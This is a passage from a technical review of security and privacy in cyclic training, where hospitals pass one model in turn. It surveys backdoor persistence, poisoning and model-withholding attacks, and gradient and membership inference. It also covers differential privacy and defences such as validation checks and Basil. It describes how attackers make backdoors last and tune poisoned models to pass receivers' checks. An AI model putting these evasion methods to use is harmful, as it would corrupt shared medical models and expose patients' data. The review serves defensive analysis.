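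Two of Seddik and colleagues' assumptions fail in a typical cycle of hospitals. They assume that each trainer takes one step at a time, but a hospital usually trains for a whole epoch and may be able to plant a backdoor in a single visit. They also assume that attackers do not know when training will end, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew could poison only the final steps and avoid absorption entirely. If hospitals agree in advance on a fixed order and number of cycles, every member knows when training will end.

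### How long backdoors survive honest training

Most measurements of backdoor persistence come from federated averaging. They show how well honest training removes a backdoor, but not how large a backdoor one institution would pass to the next in cyclic training.

Neves planted several kinds of backdoor, most of them in groups of 1,000 simulated participants, ten of whom trained in each round. One of the ten was malicious in each of the first 300 rounds, and after that everyone trained honestly. The attacker chose an existing kind of image or sentence and taught the model to give the wrong answer for it, so none of the backdoors needed a special mark on the input.

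| Backdoor accuracy | During the attack | 100 rounds later | 300 rounds later | 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs classified as trucks | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% | 54.7% |
| Southwest Airlines planes classified as trucks | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Dogs classified as cats, no dogs in the honest data | 94.7% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 87.0% |
| Camels classified as clouds, no camels in the honest data | 98.0% | 73.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% |
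| Sevens in old Swedish handwriting read as ones | 96.0% | 70.8% | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| Negative word predicted after a sentence about Athens | 100% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows fit the simplified model. Honest participants had correctly labelled dogs, which contradicted the first backdoor, and it faded most. They had few or no pictures of Southwest planes, and that backdoor hardly faded. The last row does not fit. The sentence about Athens was also meant to be rare, yet its backdoor was gone within 300 rounds. The camel backdoor also lost most of its accuracy, although the honest data contained no camels. Later training can evidently disturb a backdoor by changing weights it shares with other tasks, so rarity alone does not guarantee that a backdoor will last.

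Even the backdoor that honest data contradicted worked more than half the time after 600 rounds. At the same learning rate, a round of averaging moves the weights about as far as one visit in a cycle, so 600 rounds correspond very roughly to 60 cycles of ten institutions. Sheller and colleagues trained their cyclic models for at most 20 cycles. The comparison is loose, partly because Neves started the attack late in training, when honest updates were small. Still, it suggests that r = 0.35 is much too optimistic for a backdoor planted near the end of training.

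The speed of decay also changes over time, so a constant r cannot describe it. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of attacks on federated surveillance systems, found that backdoor accuracy fell quickly while it was above 40%, then remained at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. The most persistent backdoor had not settled below 20% after 919 honest rounds. A group that extrapolated from the first few rounds would greatly underestimate how long the backdoor lasts.

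How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the attacker's method. In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared four attacks that all reached nearly 100% backdoor accuracy and stopped after 100 rounds. At round 300, the attack they had designed to last was still at 80%, while the other three had dropped below 40%. *SPA* (2025) reports a backdoor that stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, with no defence in place. Backdoors from older methods faded as averaging diluted them.

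These attacks do not need many compromised participants. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a single participant. The server picked a tenth of the participants in each of 50 rounds, so the attacker could expect to take part about five times. The attack succeeded 70–100% of the time in most of the scenarios tested, which covered 12 defences. In another of Neves's tests, one participant out of 1,000 attacked whenever the server picked it, about 15 times in 1,000 rounds. By the end, its backdoors worked 79% to 97% of the time. In cyclic learning, an institution trains the model once per cycle, so it would have 15 opportunities to attack in 15 cycles.

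Two experiments more closely resemble a group of hospitals. Neves also simulated 20 institutions with 1,024 images each, all of which trained in every round. Four of them were malicious for 300 rounds, and both kinds of backdoor he tried exceeded 90% accuracy. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated models for medical images, reports backdoor success rates under federated averaging of up to 99.93% on one collection and 100% on another. Dilution by a majority of honest institutions is therefore often too weak a defence on its own, and training in a chain doesn't provide it.

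### Attacks on models trained in sequence

Published attacks on cyclic training are rare. No study appears to have planted a backdoor at one hospital in a plain cycle and measured it at each later hospital. Some work on ring-shaped networks, such as *FedSharp* (2026), includes Byzantine nodes, but each node sends its model to several successors, so recipients can compare models.

The closest study is *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023). They name cyclic institutional incremental learning as a setting at risk and argue that poisoning a few institutions could compromise the whole system. Their experiments, however, use standard continual learning tests. The main one has ten tasks, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged differently. They poisoned 5% of one task's training images with a small pattern and checked whether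 that pattern made the model misclassify images from the other tasks.

One method generates artificial examples of old tasks to prevent forgetting. With this method, poisoning the first task reduced accuracy on marked images from all later tasks to nearly zero, while poisoning the last task reduced it by only about 30% on earlier tasks. Zhong and colleagues argue that this weaker effect on earlier tasks would not protect institutions in a cycle, because every institution eventually trains after the compromised one. It seems right that every institution would be exposed, but they did not test the argument.

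The attacks needed very little poisoned data. With a method that penalises changes to important weights, poisoning 0.1% of the first task's images, or about 60, reduced average accuracy on marked images from all ten tasks to 14.48%, about 80% below the figure without an attack. The attacks were weaker on CIFAR photographs, where the methods were also worse at preventing forgetting. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models were forgetting the backdoor along with the earlier tasks.

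Guo and colleagues also found that forgetting can remove a backdoor. They planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five photograph tasks. All three failed after the model was trained on two or three more tasks, even though it was trained with learning without forgetting. Training on the new tasks shifted the model's attention away from the trigger.

They then designed backdoors that rely on parts of the network that later training barely changes. In one test, the weights of 200 such neurons changed by 0.05 on average over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons picked at random. The backdoors had high success rates with all six continual-learning methods they tried, even when the attacker influenced only one task. In a cycle, unlike in these experiments, all institutions train the model for the same task. Later hospitals' data may therefore contradict the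 backdoor more directly, but training on it should also change the network less.

Methods that reduce forgetting may also make the damage last longer. Guo and colleagues found that penalising changes to important weights kept the network more stable than replaying old examples. In the one-weight example, adding the penalty λ(x − v)²/2 with λ = 1 raises r from 0.35 to 0.55 for a ten-step visit. After three honest visits, 1.7 of the original shift of 10 would remain instead of 0.4.

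Cyclical weight consolidation also relies on each institution to report how important each weight is to its own data. A compromised institution could exaggerate the importance of the weights it had changed, so that training at later institutions would alter them less. The other institutions cannot verify these estimates without seeing the data behind them. A group that adopts such a method to improve accuracy should therefore test whether it also preserves backdoors.

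### Attackers in networks without a server

Gossip learning has no server either, but its participants average their models with their neighbours'. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of 100 and 150 participants. Up to 30% of the participants added a mark to some of their images of handwritten digits and labelled those images as zeros.

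When participants sent the model in many small parts, honest participants' models misclassified 10–20% of marked digits as zeros in most of the networks, which was 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. Honest participants were much more vulnerable when each message contained the whole model. Pham and colleagues attribute the protection that smaller messages provide to dilution. In cyclic training, institutions always send the whole model, and the recipient has no model of its own to merge it with.

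The attackers' location mattered most in networks where a few participants had a large share of the connections. In one such network of 150 participants, placing 45 attackers at the best-connected points instead of at random raised backdoor accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. In a network with more even connections, this placement made a difference of one point.

Gabrielli and Tolomei searched more systematically for the most damaging positions. They simulated 50 participants, five of them malicious, for 30 rounds. Their method estimates how much of the attackers' influence reaches honest participants in the time available, including influence that passes through several others.

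| Average backdoor success among honest participants | Attackers placed at random | Attackers placed by the best version of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a few heavily connected hubs | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Small dense core with a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Ten tight groups joined in a ring | 38.6% | 44.6% |

A security test that places attackers at random can therefore make a network look much safer than it is. The same caution applies to cyclic training, even though a cycle has no hubs because each institution has one predecessor and one successor. Testers should vary the attacker's place in the training order and include the case where it trains last.

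Gabrielli and Tolomei also show that a backdoor spreading around a plain ring survives for only a few hops. This result does not apply to cyclic training. In their ring, each participant averages its own model with those of its two neighbours, so a malicious neighbour has a weight of one third and the backdoor weakens at every hop. In cyclic training, one model passes from institution to institution without being averaged, so only the training at each institution can weaken the backdoor.

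Cyclic training also lets an attacker renew its attack regularly. In an experiment with one attacker and no defence, *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) found that backdoor success fell by only 30 percentage points in the 80 rounds after the attacker stopped, and rose again quickly when the attacker resumed. In cyclic training, a compromised institution would normally wait for only M − 1 honest visits before its next turn.

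### When the model does not come back

An institution can sabotage training without changing the weights, by keeping the model and never sending it on. Chen, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack*, study this in networks where each participant trains the model and passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour. One malicious participant discards some of the models that reach it. However small the probability of discarding each one, every model in circulation eventually disappears, so starting with several copies only delays the loss.

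An attacking institution that discards the model only occasionally is hard to identify, because it passes the model on normally at other times. If it discarded the model on 10% of its visits, training would have only a 12% chance of completing 20 cycles without interruption. The loss is still easier to trace in a cycle than in a random network, where nobody knows who should have the model next. The order of a cycle is known, so the next institution expects the model at a particular time.

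Confirmation of receipt, the safeguard Maejima and colleagues propose, is not enough to prevent the loss of the model. The attacker that Chen and colleagues describe replies normally to network checks of this kind, so it could confirm receipt, wait for the sender to delete its copy, and then discard the model.

Discarding models can also bias the result. Chen and colleagues replace lost models by having honest participants duplicate the ones they still receive. They prove that training can then continue and converge, but the result may differ from the best shared model because the attack changes how often each participant's data contribute. If the attacker discards every model it receives, its own data contribute nothing.

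A crash can do the same damage as an attack. *Self-Regulating Random Walks for Resilient Decentralized Learning on Graphs* (2024) points out that if the participant or connection holding the only copy of the model fails, the group loses all its progress. In federated averaging, if a participant fails mid-round, only that participant's update is lost, because the server still has the model from the start of the round.

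## What the travelling model reveals about private data

An institution can follow the training procedure exactly and still try to learn about its partners' patients. Security researchers call such a participant "honest but curious". Keeping each institution's records on site does not prevent this. Sheller and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model's weights necessarily encode information about its training data, and that attackers may be able to extract it.

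### Membership inference and reconstruction

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If everyone in the training set had cancer, a successful attack reveals a diagnosis. The attack works because models are often slightly more confident about examples they were trained on.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to individual patients in seven medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients to compare the models' confidence about the same patient with and without that patient in the training data. They used the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well attacks could tell whether a patient was in the training data. Across all patients together, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for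 a few patients they were almost always right. Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin images, no patient had a score of 0.95 or more with a small network, but about one in ten did with a much larger one. Patients from groups with few records in the training data were often among the most exposed.

These attacks need only the finished model's predictions, so it makes no difference whether the institutions trained it in a cycle, in parallel or on pooled data.

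In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the training data themselves, usually from a gradient. Suppose a network's first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, and a batch contains one image. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times some number, and the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) is that number. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the pixel's value exactly. With a larger batch, the gradients of several images add up, and the attacker has to separate them.

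*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses a method based on error-correcting codes to separate the images in a batch. From a single gradient of an honestly trained network, the attack recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, along with their labels.

Other attacks start from a random image and adjust it until it would produce the observed gradient. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that this approach is unlikely to work against modern image classifiers and object detectors, even with one image per batch. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a model that turns MRI scans of the brain into artificial CT scans. With one image per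 batch and 30,000 rounds of adjustment, the attack recovered only the coarse outlines of the anatomy. The risk depends heavily on the attack and the network, so the failure of one kind of attack does not mean that another will fail.

### Who can isolate one institution's update

The model that an institution receives in a cycle mixes all the earlier contributions, which makes it harder to trace anything to one institution. However, if the institutions on either side of a third compare notes, they can subtract the model it received from the model it sent. In the notation used earlier, they obtain

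x(m,K) − x(m,0) = −η Σₖ gₘ(x(m,k))

This is the m-th institution's update, without any other institution's contribution. If the visit lasted one step of plain gradient descent, dividing by −η gives the exact gradient, which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack requires. After a longer visit, the neighbours get only the sum of many gradients, each calculated at different weights. That makes reconstruction harder, but *NL-SME* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing images from such multi-step updates without replaying the training.

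Passing on the Adam optimiser's running averages reveals more. With Sheller and colleagues' settings, each step replaces the average gradient a by a′ = 0.9a + 0.1g, where g is the new gradient. After a one-step visit, the institutions before and after the sender could collude to calculate its gradient as g = 10a′ − 9a. After a long visit, the next institution can read off a weighted average of the sender's latest gradients without colluding, because the sender's gradients make up 1 − 0.9^K of the running average after K steps, which is 65% after 10 steps and 99% after 44. This average mixes many batches, so how much an attacker could reconstruct from it is an open question. Leaving the running averages out of the hand-over avoids the problem, but Huang and colleagues found that passing them on improved accuracy.

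Some arrangements let one party isolate an update without a partner:

- In a cycle of two, such as the one Remedios and colleagues ran, each institution is both the predecessor and the successor of the other. It can subtract the model it sent from the one it gets back.
- A relay server that can read the model sees every hand-over, so it can isolate every update.
- If the group sends the model to everyone for testing after each cycle, the second-to-last institution can isolate the last one's update. It knows which model it handed over and receives the result with everyone else. Similarly, the second institution in the next cycle can isolate the first one's update.

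A random order makes collusion less reliable. Among ten institutions, two particular colluders land directly on either side of a given third institution in only one cycle in 45 on average, whereas in a fixed order they do so in every cycle or in none. But a random order also spreads the risk, since any two colluders will eventually surround every other institution if training lasts long enough.

In federated averaging, the server receives every institution's update separately, so it can attack without colluding with anyone. Raggio and colleagues tested whether a curious server could tell if a scan was in a hospital's training set, using the MRI-to-CT model trained by four hospitals for 20 rounds. The attacker calculated the gradient for the scan and checked how closely its direction matched that hospital's update, compared with the other hospitals' updates. The areas under the ROC curve were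 0.92 to 0.99. These figures are close to a worst case because the attacker already had the exact MRI and CT scans. Two colluding neighbours in a cycle could make a similar calculation, since they would have the starting model, the update and their own updates for comparison.

Secure aggregation is the usual protection against a server that tries to infer private data from each institution's update. Each pair of institutions agrees on secret random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server sees only scrambled updates, but the random numbers cancel when it adds the updates together, so the total is correct.

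With secure aggregation, the scores in Raggio and colleagues' test fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, and the quality of the artificial CT scans did not decline. They describe these scores as near random, but 0.23 is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An attacker who knew that the results for the hospital with the 0.23 score were reversed could flip them and get 0.77.

Secure aggregation cannot protect a chain, because only one model exists at a time and there is nothing to add it to. The next institution also needs the model's true weights to continue training.

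| Arrangement | Who can isolate one institution's update |
|---|---|
| Cycle of three or more institutions | its two neighbours together |
| Cycle of two institutions | the other institution |
| Cycle with a relay server that can read the model | the server |
| Federated averaging | the server |
| Federated averaging with secure aggregation | all the other institutions together |

An institution that sees the model repeatedly can also learn about private data from how the model changes. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, notes that an observer may be able to tell when examples with a certain property first entered the training data. So a hospital that adds new patients between cycles could reveal a change in its cases.

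### Tampering that makes the model reveal more

Sheller and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could also tamper with training so that the model encodes more about other participants' data than the task requires. This attack uses the same access as poisoning, but its purpose is to expose data.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the next hospital has a certain patient's scan. The attacker trains the model to get that scan badly wrong, then passes the model on. If the hospital has the scan, its training will push hard to correct the error. If it does not, the error will probably shrink much less. An accomplice who receives the model right after the hospital can check how much the error shrank. Without an accomplice, the attacker has to wait until the model returns, by which time other institutions have changed it too. Averaging the institutions' models would weaken this attack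 by diluting the change.

Hasan (2023), in *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning*, describes an attack that aims to imitate a whole class of data that only the victim has. The attacker uses a generator, a network that produces artificial examples, and influences the shared training so that the victim's updates reveal more about the class. Hasan lists three limitations: the attack requires a change to the shared model's architecture, its influence may become insignificant after several iterations, and it produces imitations rather than exact copies of the victim's records. The architecture change should make the attack easier to notice in a cycle, where the institutions agree on the architecture in advance.

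Protected hardware can make tampering harder. Differential privacy instead limits what an attacker can learn about any one patient, even if the tampering succeeds.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy requires some randomness in training, so that the result would be almost as likely with or without any one record. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

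Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. Lower values of both mean stronger privacy.

The definition limits membership inference. If an attacker mistakes 1% of the people outside the training data for members, the attacker can correctly identify an actual member with a probability of at most e^ε × 1% + δ. When δ is negligible, this limit is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 47% for ε = 3.84. For ε = 6.11 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit at this error rate. Real attacks may succeed much less often than these limits allow.

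The usual way to achieve differential privacy in training is to change each gradient step. The institution calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the b records in a batch and shortens any that are longer than a limit C, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to their sum:

g = (1/b) (Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise)

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. The noise has a standard deviation of σC for every weight. Clipping prevents any one patient from changing the sum by more than C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

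*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning for Clinical Data* (Beaulieu-Jones, Finlayson and colleagues, 2018) added this step to cyclical weight transfer. Each institution tracks its own ε during training and leaves the cycle when it has used up its budget. In one experiment, models predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using demographic details, diagnoses and laboratory tests from the first 24 hours. Five hospitals with 27,395 patients supplied the training data, and five others supplied the test data. A second experiment used gene activity to distinguish two types of breast cancer in 994 patients, whom the researchers grouped into three sites.

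| Area under the ROC curve | Pooled | Pooled, private | Cyclic | Cyclic, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, one hospital | 0.743 | 0.683 | 0.738 | 0.662 |
| Intensive care, five hospitals | 0.808 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| Breast cancer, three sites | 0.767 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.744 |

Private training lowered the cyclic model's performance by less than 0.01 when five hospitals took part, compared with 0.076 when only one hospital trained it. The noise added for privacy reduces performance less when there is more data, so private training gives hospitals an additional reason to cooperate.

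The accuracy figures make the privacy guarantees look stronger than they are. With δ at 10⁻⁵, the highest ε was 3.84 in the intensive-care experiment and 6.11 in the cancer experiment, at the smallest site. As calculated above, an ε of 6.11 gives an individual patient little formal protection.

Differential privacy puts small institutions at a disadvantage because each patient takes part in a larger share of the training steps, which uses up the privacy budget faster. A batch of 100 contains about 2.3% of the patients at a hospital with 4,328, compared with 0.4% of the pooled data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to learn anything useful under differential privacy from a site with fewer than about 100 patients. Every institution in both of Sheller and colleagues' brain-tumour studies had fewer than that.

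This kind of noise does protect against colluding neighbours, because each institution adds it before handing over the model. It also protects against tampering, because the guarantee holds whatever weights the institution received. However, the guarantee applies to single records, and a patient may have several. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger differential privacy reduced the risk to individual patients, but at ε = 1 the risk to some patients still exceeded the limit for a single record. Counting all of a patient's records together would fix this but require more noise.

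### Less noise for a model on a ring

The method above assumes that an attacker may see everything an institution sends. In a cycle, most participants see the model only once per circuit, after many others have changed it. Cyffers and Bellet (2020), in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, asked whether this limited view allows participants to add less noise. They define network differential privacy, which applies the (ε, δ) limit to what each participant sees and protects a participant's whole dataset rather than a single record.

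One result for a fixed ring concerns a running total to which n participants each add a number in turn. Only every (n − 1)th contribution includes noise. Between two visits to the same participant, the total passes through the n − 1 others, so each participant sees the others' numbers only as a sum that includes noise. If ten participants complete 20 circuits, they add noise about 22 times instead of 200, which reduces the standard deviation of the error to about a third. In general, the error falls by a factor of about √n, which matches what a trusted central party could achieve.

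The proof assumes that everyone follows the procedure, that secure channels hide messages from outsiders and that nobody colludes. The order can be public. The guarantee fails if two participants share what they have seen. If they are the neighbours of a third participant, they can subtract one total from the other and, on most circuits, get that participant's exact number with no noise. Cyffers and Bellet suggest that everyone add a little noise instead. With ten participants, each would add about a third of the usual amount after the first circuit, so a participant between two colluders would still have much weaker protection than the others.

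The ring result covers sums and counts, not the training of a model. In gradient descent, later noisy steps gradually hide an earlier contribution, but the next institution in a fixed ring receives the model before any such steps. Cyffers and Bellet point out that it therefore learns as much as if it could see everything. Their result for training uses a random route, where each participant sends the model to a group member chosen uniformly at random and nobody knows the route. If c of the n participants collude, the guarantee is as strong as for n/c participants without collusion. The loss is small with 2,000 participants, as in their training experiment, but two colluders among ten hospitals would reduce the protection to that of a group of five.

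Yakimenka, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Straggler-Resilient Differentially-Private Decentralized Learning*, extended the theory to gradient descent on a fixed ring. If an institution's noise gives it (ε, δ)-privacy for one visit, their bound for h visits is

ε√(h ln(1/δ) / ln(1.25/δ)) + ε²h / (4 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 20 visits, this comes to about 4.8. The size of the ring makes no difference for a given number of visits, as expected if the next institution sees each update directly. Reshuffling the order every cycle improved privacy in the long run, especially in large groups.

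With reshuffled orders, the added noise reduced accuracy from about 99% to 90% on handwritten digits and from about 70% to 42% at best on CIFAR-10 photographs. These drops are far larger than the one Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues reported, probably in part because hiding an institution's whole dataset takes more noise than hiding one record. The theorems also assume bowl-shaped loss functions, so they do not prove that the image classifiers were private.

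Later work deals with networks in which participants can send the model only to certain others. Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024), in *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, calculate the privacy loss separately for each pair of participants and find that those closer together in the network generally learn more about each other. In a test with 2,048 participants and the same average privacy loss, a travelling model reached 90% accuracy in a fully connected network, against 70% for gossip averaging. But the loss to a close neighbour can be much greater than the average, and Cyffers and colleagues warn that separate budgets for each pair can give a false sense of security.

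Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, calculate the privacy loss more precisely for a model that makes several training steps at each stop. Their calculation gives a lower ε for the same noise, so participants can add less noise for the same guarantee. It can also give a guarantee for single records instead of whole datasets, which suits hospitals better.

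Another option is to hide who trained the model. In Egger, Lage and colleagues' *Source Anonymity for Private Random Walk Decentralized Learning* (2025), a participant encrypts its updated model for a distant recipient and sends it through the network. The recipient can decrypt the model but cannot tell who sent it. This would not help in a cycle with a published order, because everyone would know who trained last.

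Averaging has an advantage here because it also combines the participants' noise. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) analyses the privacy of gossip averaging against a group of observing participants. Under a condition that participants can check in advance, the privacy guarantee matches that of a trusted central aggregator. In a fixed cycle, if an institution's neighbours collude, only its own noise protects it.

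## Checking a received model before training on it

An institution can protect itself from some harmful models by testing each one on arrival. It runs the model on its own labelled records that it has kept out of training, and refuses to continue if the model does much worse than an earlier version. The test needs no extra transfers. It catches many accidents and the crudest damage, such as invalid numbers throughout the weights or random predictions. It is less reliable when the problem is subtler, and can then reject honestly trained models or accept harmful ones.

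### Honest models that fail the test

Honest training elsewhere can lower a model's score as much as an attack would. In the two-institution example of forgetting, with ten steps per visit, institution 1's loss rises from −0.37 to 0.60 while the model is away, even though both institutions followed the procedure. The cell-outlining model lost almost all its accuracy on its first collection of images while being trained honestly on a second, so any sensible test would have rejected it.

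It is better to compare the received model with the one that arrived in the previous cycle. In the example, once the weight has settled, institution 1 receives a model with a loss of 0.60 every cycle, so a different figure would stand out. But this depends on a fixed order. If the group redraws the order every cycle to improve accuracy, the model arrives from a different predecessor each time and its score varies again. The comparison is also harder for small hospitals, because with 20 test patients, one extra mistake lowers the accuracy by five percentage points.

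In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) developed a more refined test for federated averaging. For each class, a validator calculates how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it, then how much both rates changed from the previous model. It flags the new model if these changes are unusual compared with those between recent accepted models.

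They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a single attacker who replaced the averaged model with one that classified cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With a history of 10 or 20 models, a lone validator caught every attack but wrongly flagged 11–19% of honest models. When ten participants tested each model on their own data and five votes were enough to reject it, they rejected at most 3% of honest models and missed at most 10% of the attacks.

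An institution in a plain cycle checks the model alone, like the lone validator. If ten hospitals each had that validator's false-alarm rate and made their mistakes independently, at least one would reject an untampered model in 70–88% of cycles. The real rate could be higher, because a model passed from one hospital to the next probably changes more between stops than an averaged model does between rounds.

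An institution also needs about 20 cycles to build up a history of 20 models, because it receives only one model per cycle. Sheller and colleagues trained their cyclic models for at most 20 cycles. A shorter history may not work. On a collection of handwritten characters, the test caught every attack when the history held 20 models but none when it held ten.

Hospitals in a cycle could also vote on the model if they sent it to everyone once per cycle. But they would be voting on a whole cycle of changes, so they could not tell from a rejection which institution was responsible. With ten hospitals, rejecting the model would also discard nine honest contributions along with the harmful one.

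### Harmful models that pass

The receiving institution can test a model only on ordinary records, and a backdoor need not affect the model's answers on those. The class-by-class test worked because inserting the backdoor also disturbed the model's errors on normal images. When the attacker first adjusted the model to pass the same test on its own data, the lone validator missed a third of the attacks in two of three configurations. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, also warn that a careful attacker can get past checks of this kind. This may be even easier in cyclic training, where the attacker can make gentler changes because they are not averaged with other institutions' updates.

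Zhong and colleagues found a way to detect their backdoor, but it requires the poisoned training data. Their method groups the training examples by the label the model gives them, then splits each group in two by the activity inside the network. Images marked with the trigger produce different activity from genuine examples of the same class, so they form a separate cluster. In one test with 3,000 poisoned images, the suspicious cluster contained 3,021 images, of which 2,896 were poisoned. Averaging the images in the cluster also revealed the trigger.

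The next hospital does not have those images. The method could still help an honest hospital whose data someone had tampered with, since that hospital could check its own records before handing over the model. A hospital that deliberately poisoned its data would skip the check.

Other detectors look for signs of a backdoor in a finished model, which is all a later institution has. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers backdoors in models for image, text and other tasks, and includes an analysis of detectors that overfit. A hospital would therefore need evidence that a detector works on the type of network the hospital uses and on backdoors unlike those used to develop the detector.

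### Why robust averaging needs several models

With several models to compare, a group can limit the influence of a bad one without recognising it as bad. Suppose that five institutions return the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 10 for one weight, and the last is malicious. The plain average is 2.88. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describe four common alternatives:

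- The **median** takes the middle value, here 1.1.
- The **trimmed mean** drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.2. With more attackers, it drops more values from each end.
- **Krum** chooses one of the models. It gives each model a score, the sum of its squared distances to its m − c − 2 nearest neighbours, where m is the number of models and c the number of attackers expected. The lowest score wins. Here, each value has two neighbours to count, and 1.0 wins with a score of 0.05. (On a real network, the distance covers all the weights together.)
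- **Bulyan** uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of models, then combines them with a form of trimmed mean.

Each rule needs a minimum number of models to work as intended:

| Rule | Condition | Models needed, one attacker | Models needed, three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | c < m/2 | 3 | 7 |
| Krum | c < (m − 2)/2 | 5 | 9 |
| Bulyan | c ≤ (m − 3)/4 | 7 | 15 |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum limit a malicious model's influence by comparing several models, so they don't help an institution in a plain cycle, which receives only one. The institution could add its own saved copy from the previous cycle, but the median of two values is their average, so half of a malicious model's shift would remain. Adding more old copies would hold the model back, because the median would favour weights from earlier in training.

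These rules are not reliable even with enough models. Fang and colleagues designed attacks that stay within what each rule accepts. Their attack on Krum raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. As a defense, they also tried removing the models that most increased validation loss and then applying a rule. This stopped their attacks on the trimmed mean but not on Krum.

### Basil: more than one model to choose from

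Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, keep the sequential training of a cycle but send each model to several later institutions, so that each has a choice. Let b be the largest number of attackers that the group expects. The method works as follows:

1. All the institutions put the same list of participants and the same seed into a random-number generator. They therefore all get the same random order, which stays fixed for the whole of training.
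2. Each institution stores S = b + 1 models, one from each of the S institutions before it. At the start, the starting model fills any gaps.
3. When an institution's turn comes, it draws a batch of its own data and calculates the loss of each stored model on that batch.
4. It picks the model with the lowest loss and trains it for one step on the same batch.
5. It sends the result to the next S institutions, each of which discards its oldest stored model to make room.

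If there are at most b attackers, b + 1 models from b + 1 different institutions must include at least one from an honest institution, even if all the attackers are next to one another in the cycle. The institutions must verify who sent each model, because an attacker who could pose as several institutions might supply all b + 1 models.

When two of six institutions are malicious, each institution sends its model to the next three. If the attackers are third and sixth, the first institution receives models from the fourth, fifth and sixth. It can reject the sixth institution's model and continue from the fifth's, which is the most recent from an honest institution. If every institution chooses this way, training proceeds as it would in a cycle without the attackers.

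Unlike the simple test, this choice needs no threshold for an acceptable loss, because the institution compares models it holds at the same time. If one model turns out to be bad, the institution has another recent one to train, whereas in a plain cycle it would have to stop or go back to an old copy.

The extra copies also help when a model never arrives. If an institution withholds the model, as in the attack that Chen and colleagues studied, later institutions have nothing from it to test, but they still have models from its predecessors. Elkordy and colleagues send each model to b + d + 1 successors to allow for b attackers and d institutions that drop out.

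### Sending fewer copies

When b is large, a group can save transfers by choosing an S of b or less and accepting a small risk that some institution receives only attackers' models. This happens if S attackers sit in a row. The chance that S particular neighbouring places all go to attackers in a random order of N institutions is

b/N × (b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (b − S + 1)/(N − S + 1)

A row of attackers can start at any of N places, so the chance of at least one such row is at most N times as large:

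P(failure) ≤ b!(N − S)! / ((b − S)!(N − 1)!)

| Institutions | Attackers | Copies of each model, S | Limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 33 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 33 | 15 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In a large network, sending 10 copies instead of 34 is a considerable saving and leaves a risk of about one in 2,000. Ten hospitals expecting three attackers would save only one copy by sending three instead of four, and would be left with a risk of 8%, so they should send four.

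Changing the order increases this risk. If the ten hospitals sent three copies and drew a new order in each of 20 cycles, there would be an 82% chance that all three attackers would be consecutive in at least one cycle. The formula also assumes that attackers cannot influence their positions. Elkordy and colleagues suggest the number of participants as a possible seed, but anyone can predict that number. A seed that nobody can predict or choose would be safer.

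### Basil under attack

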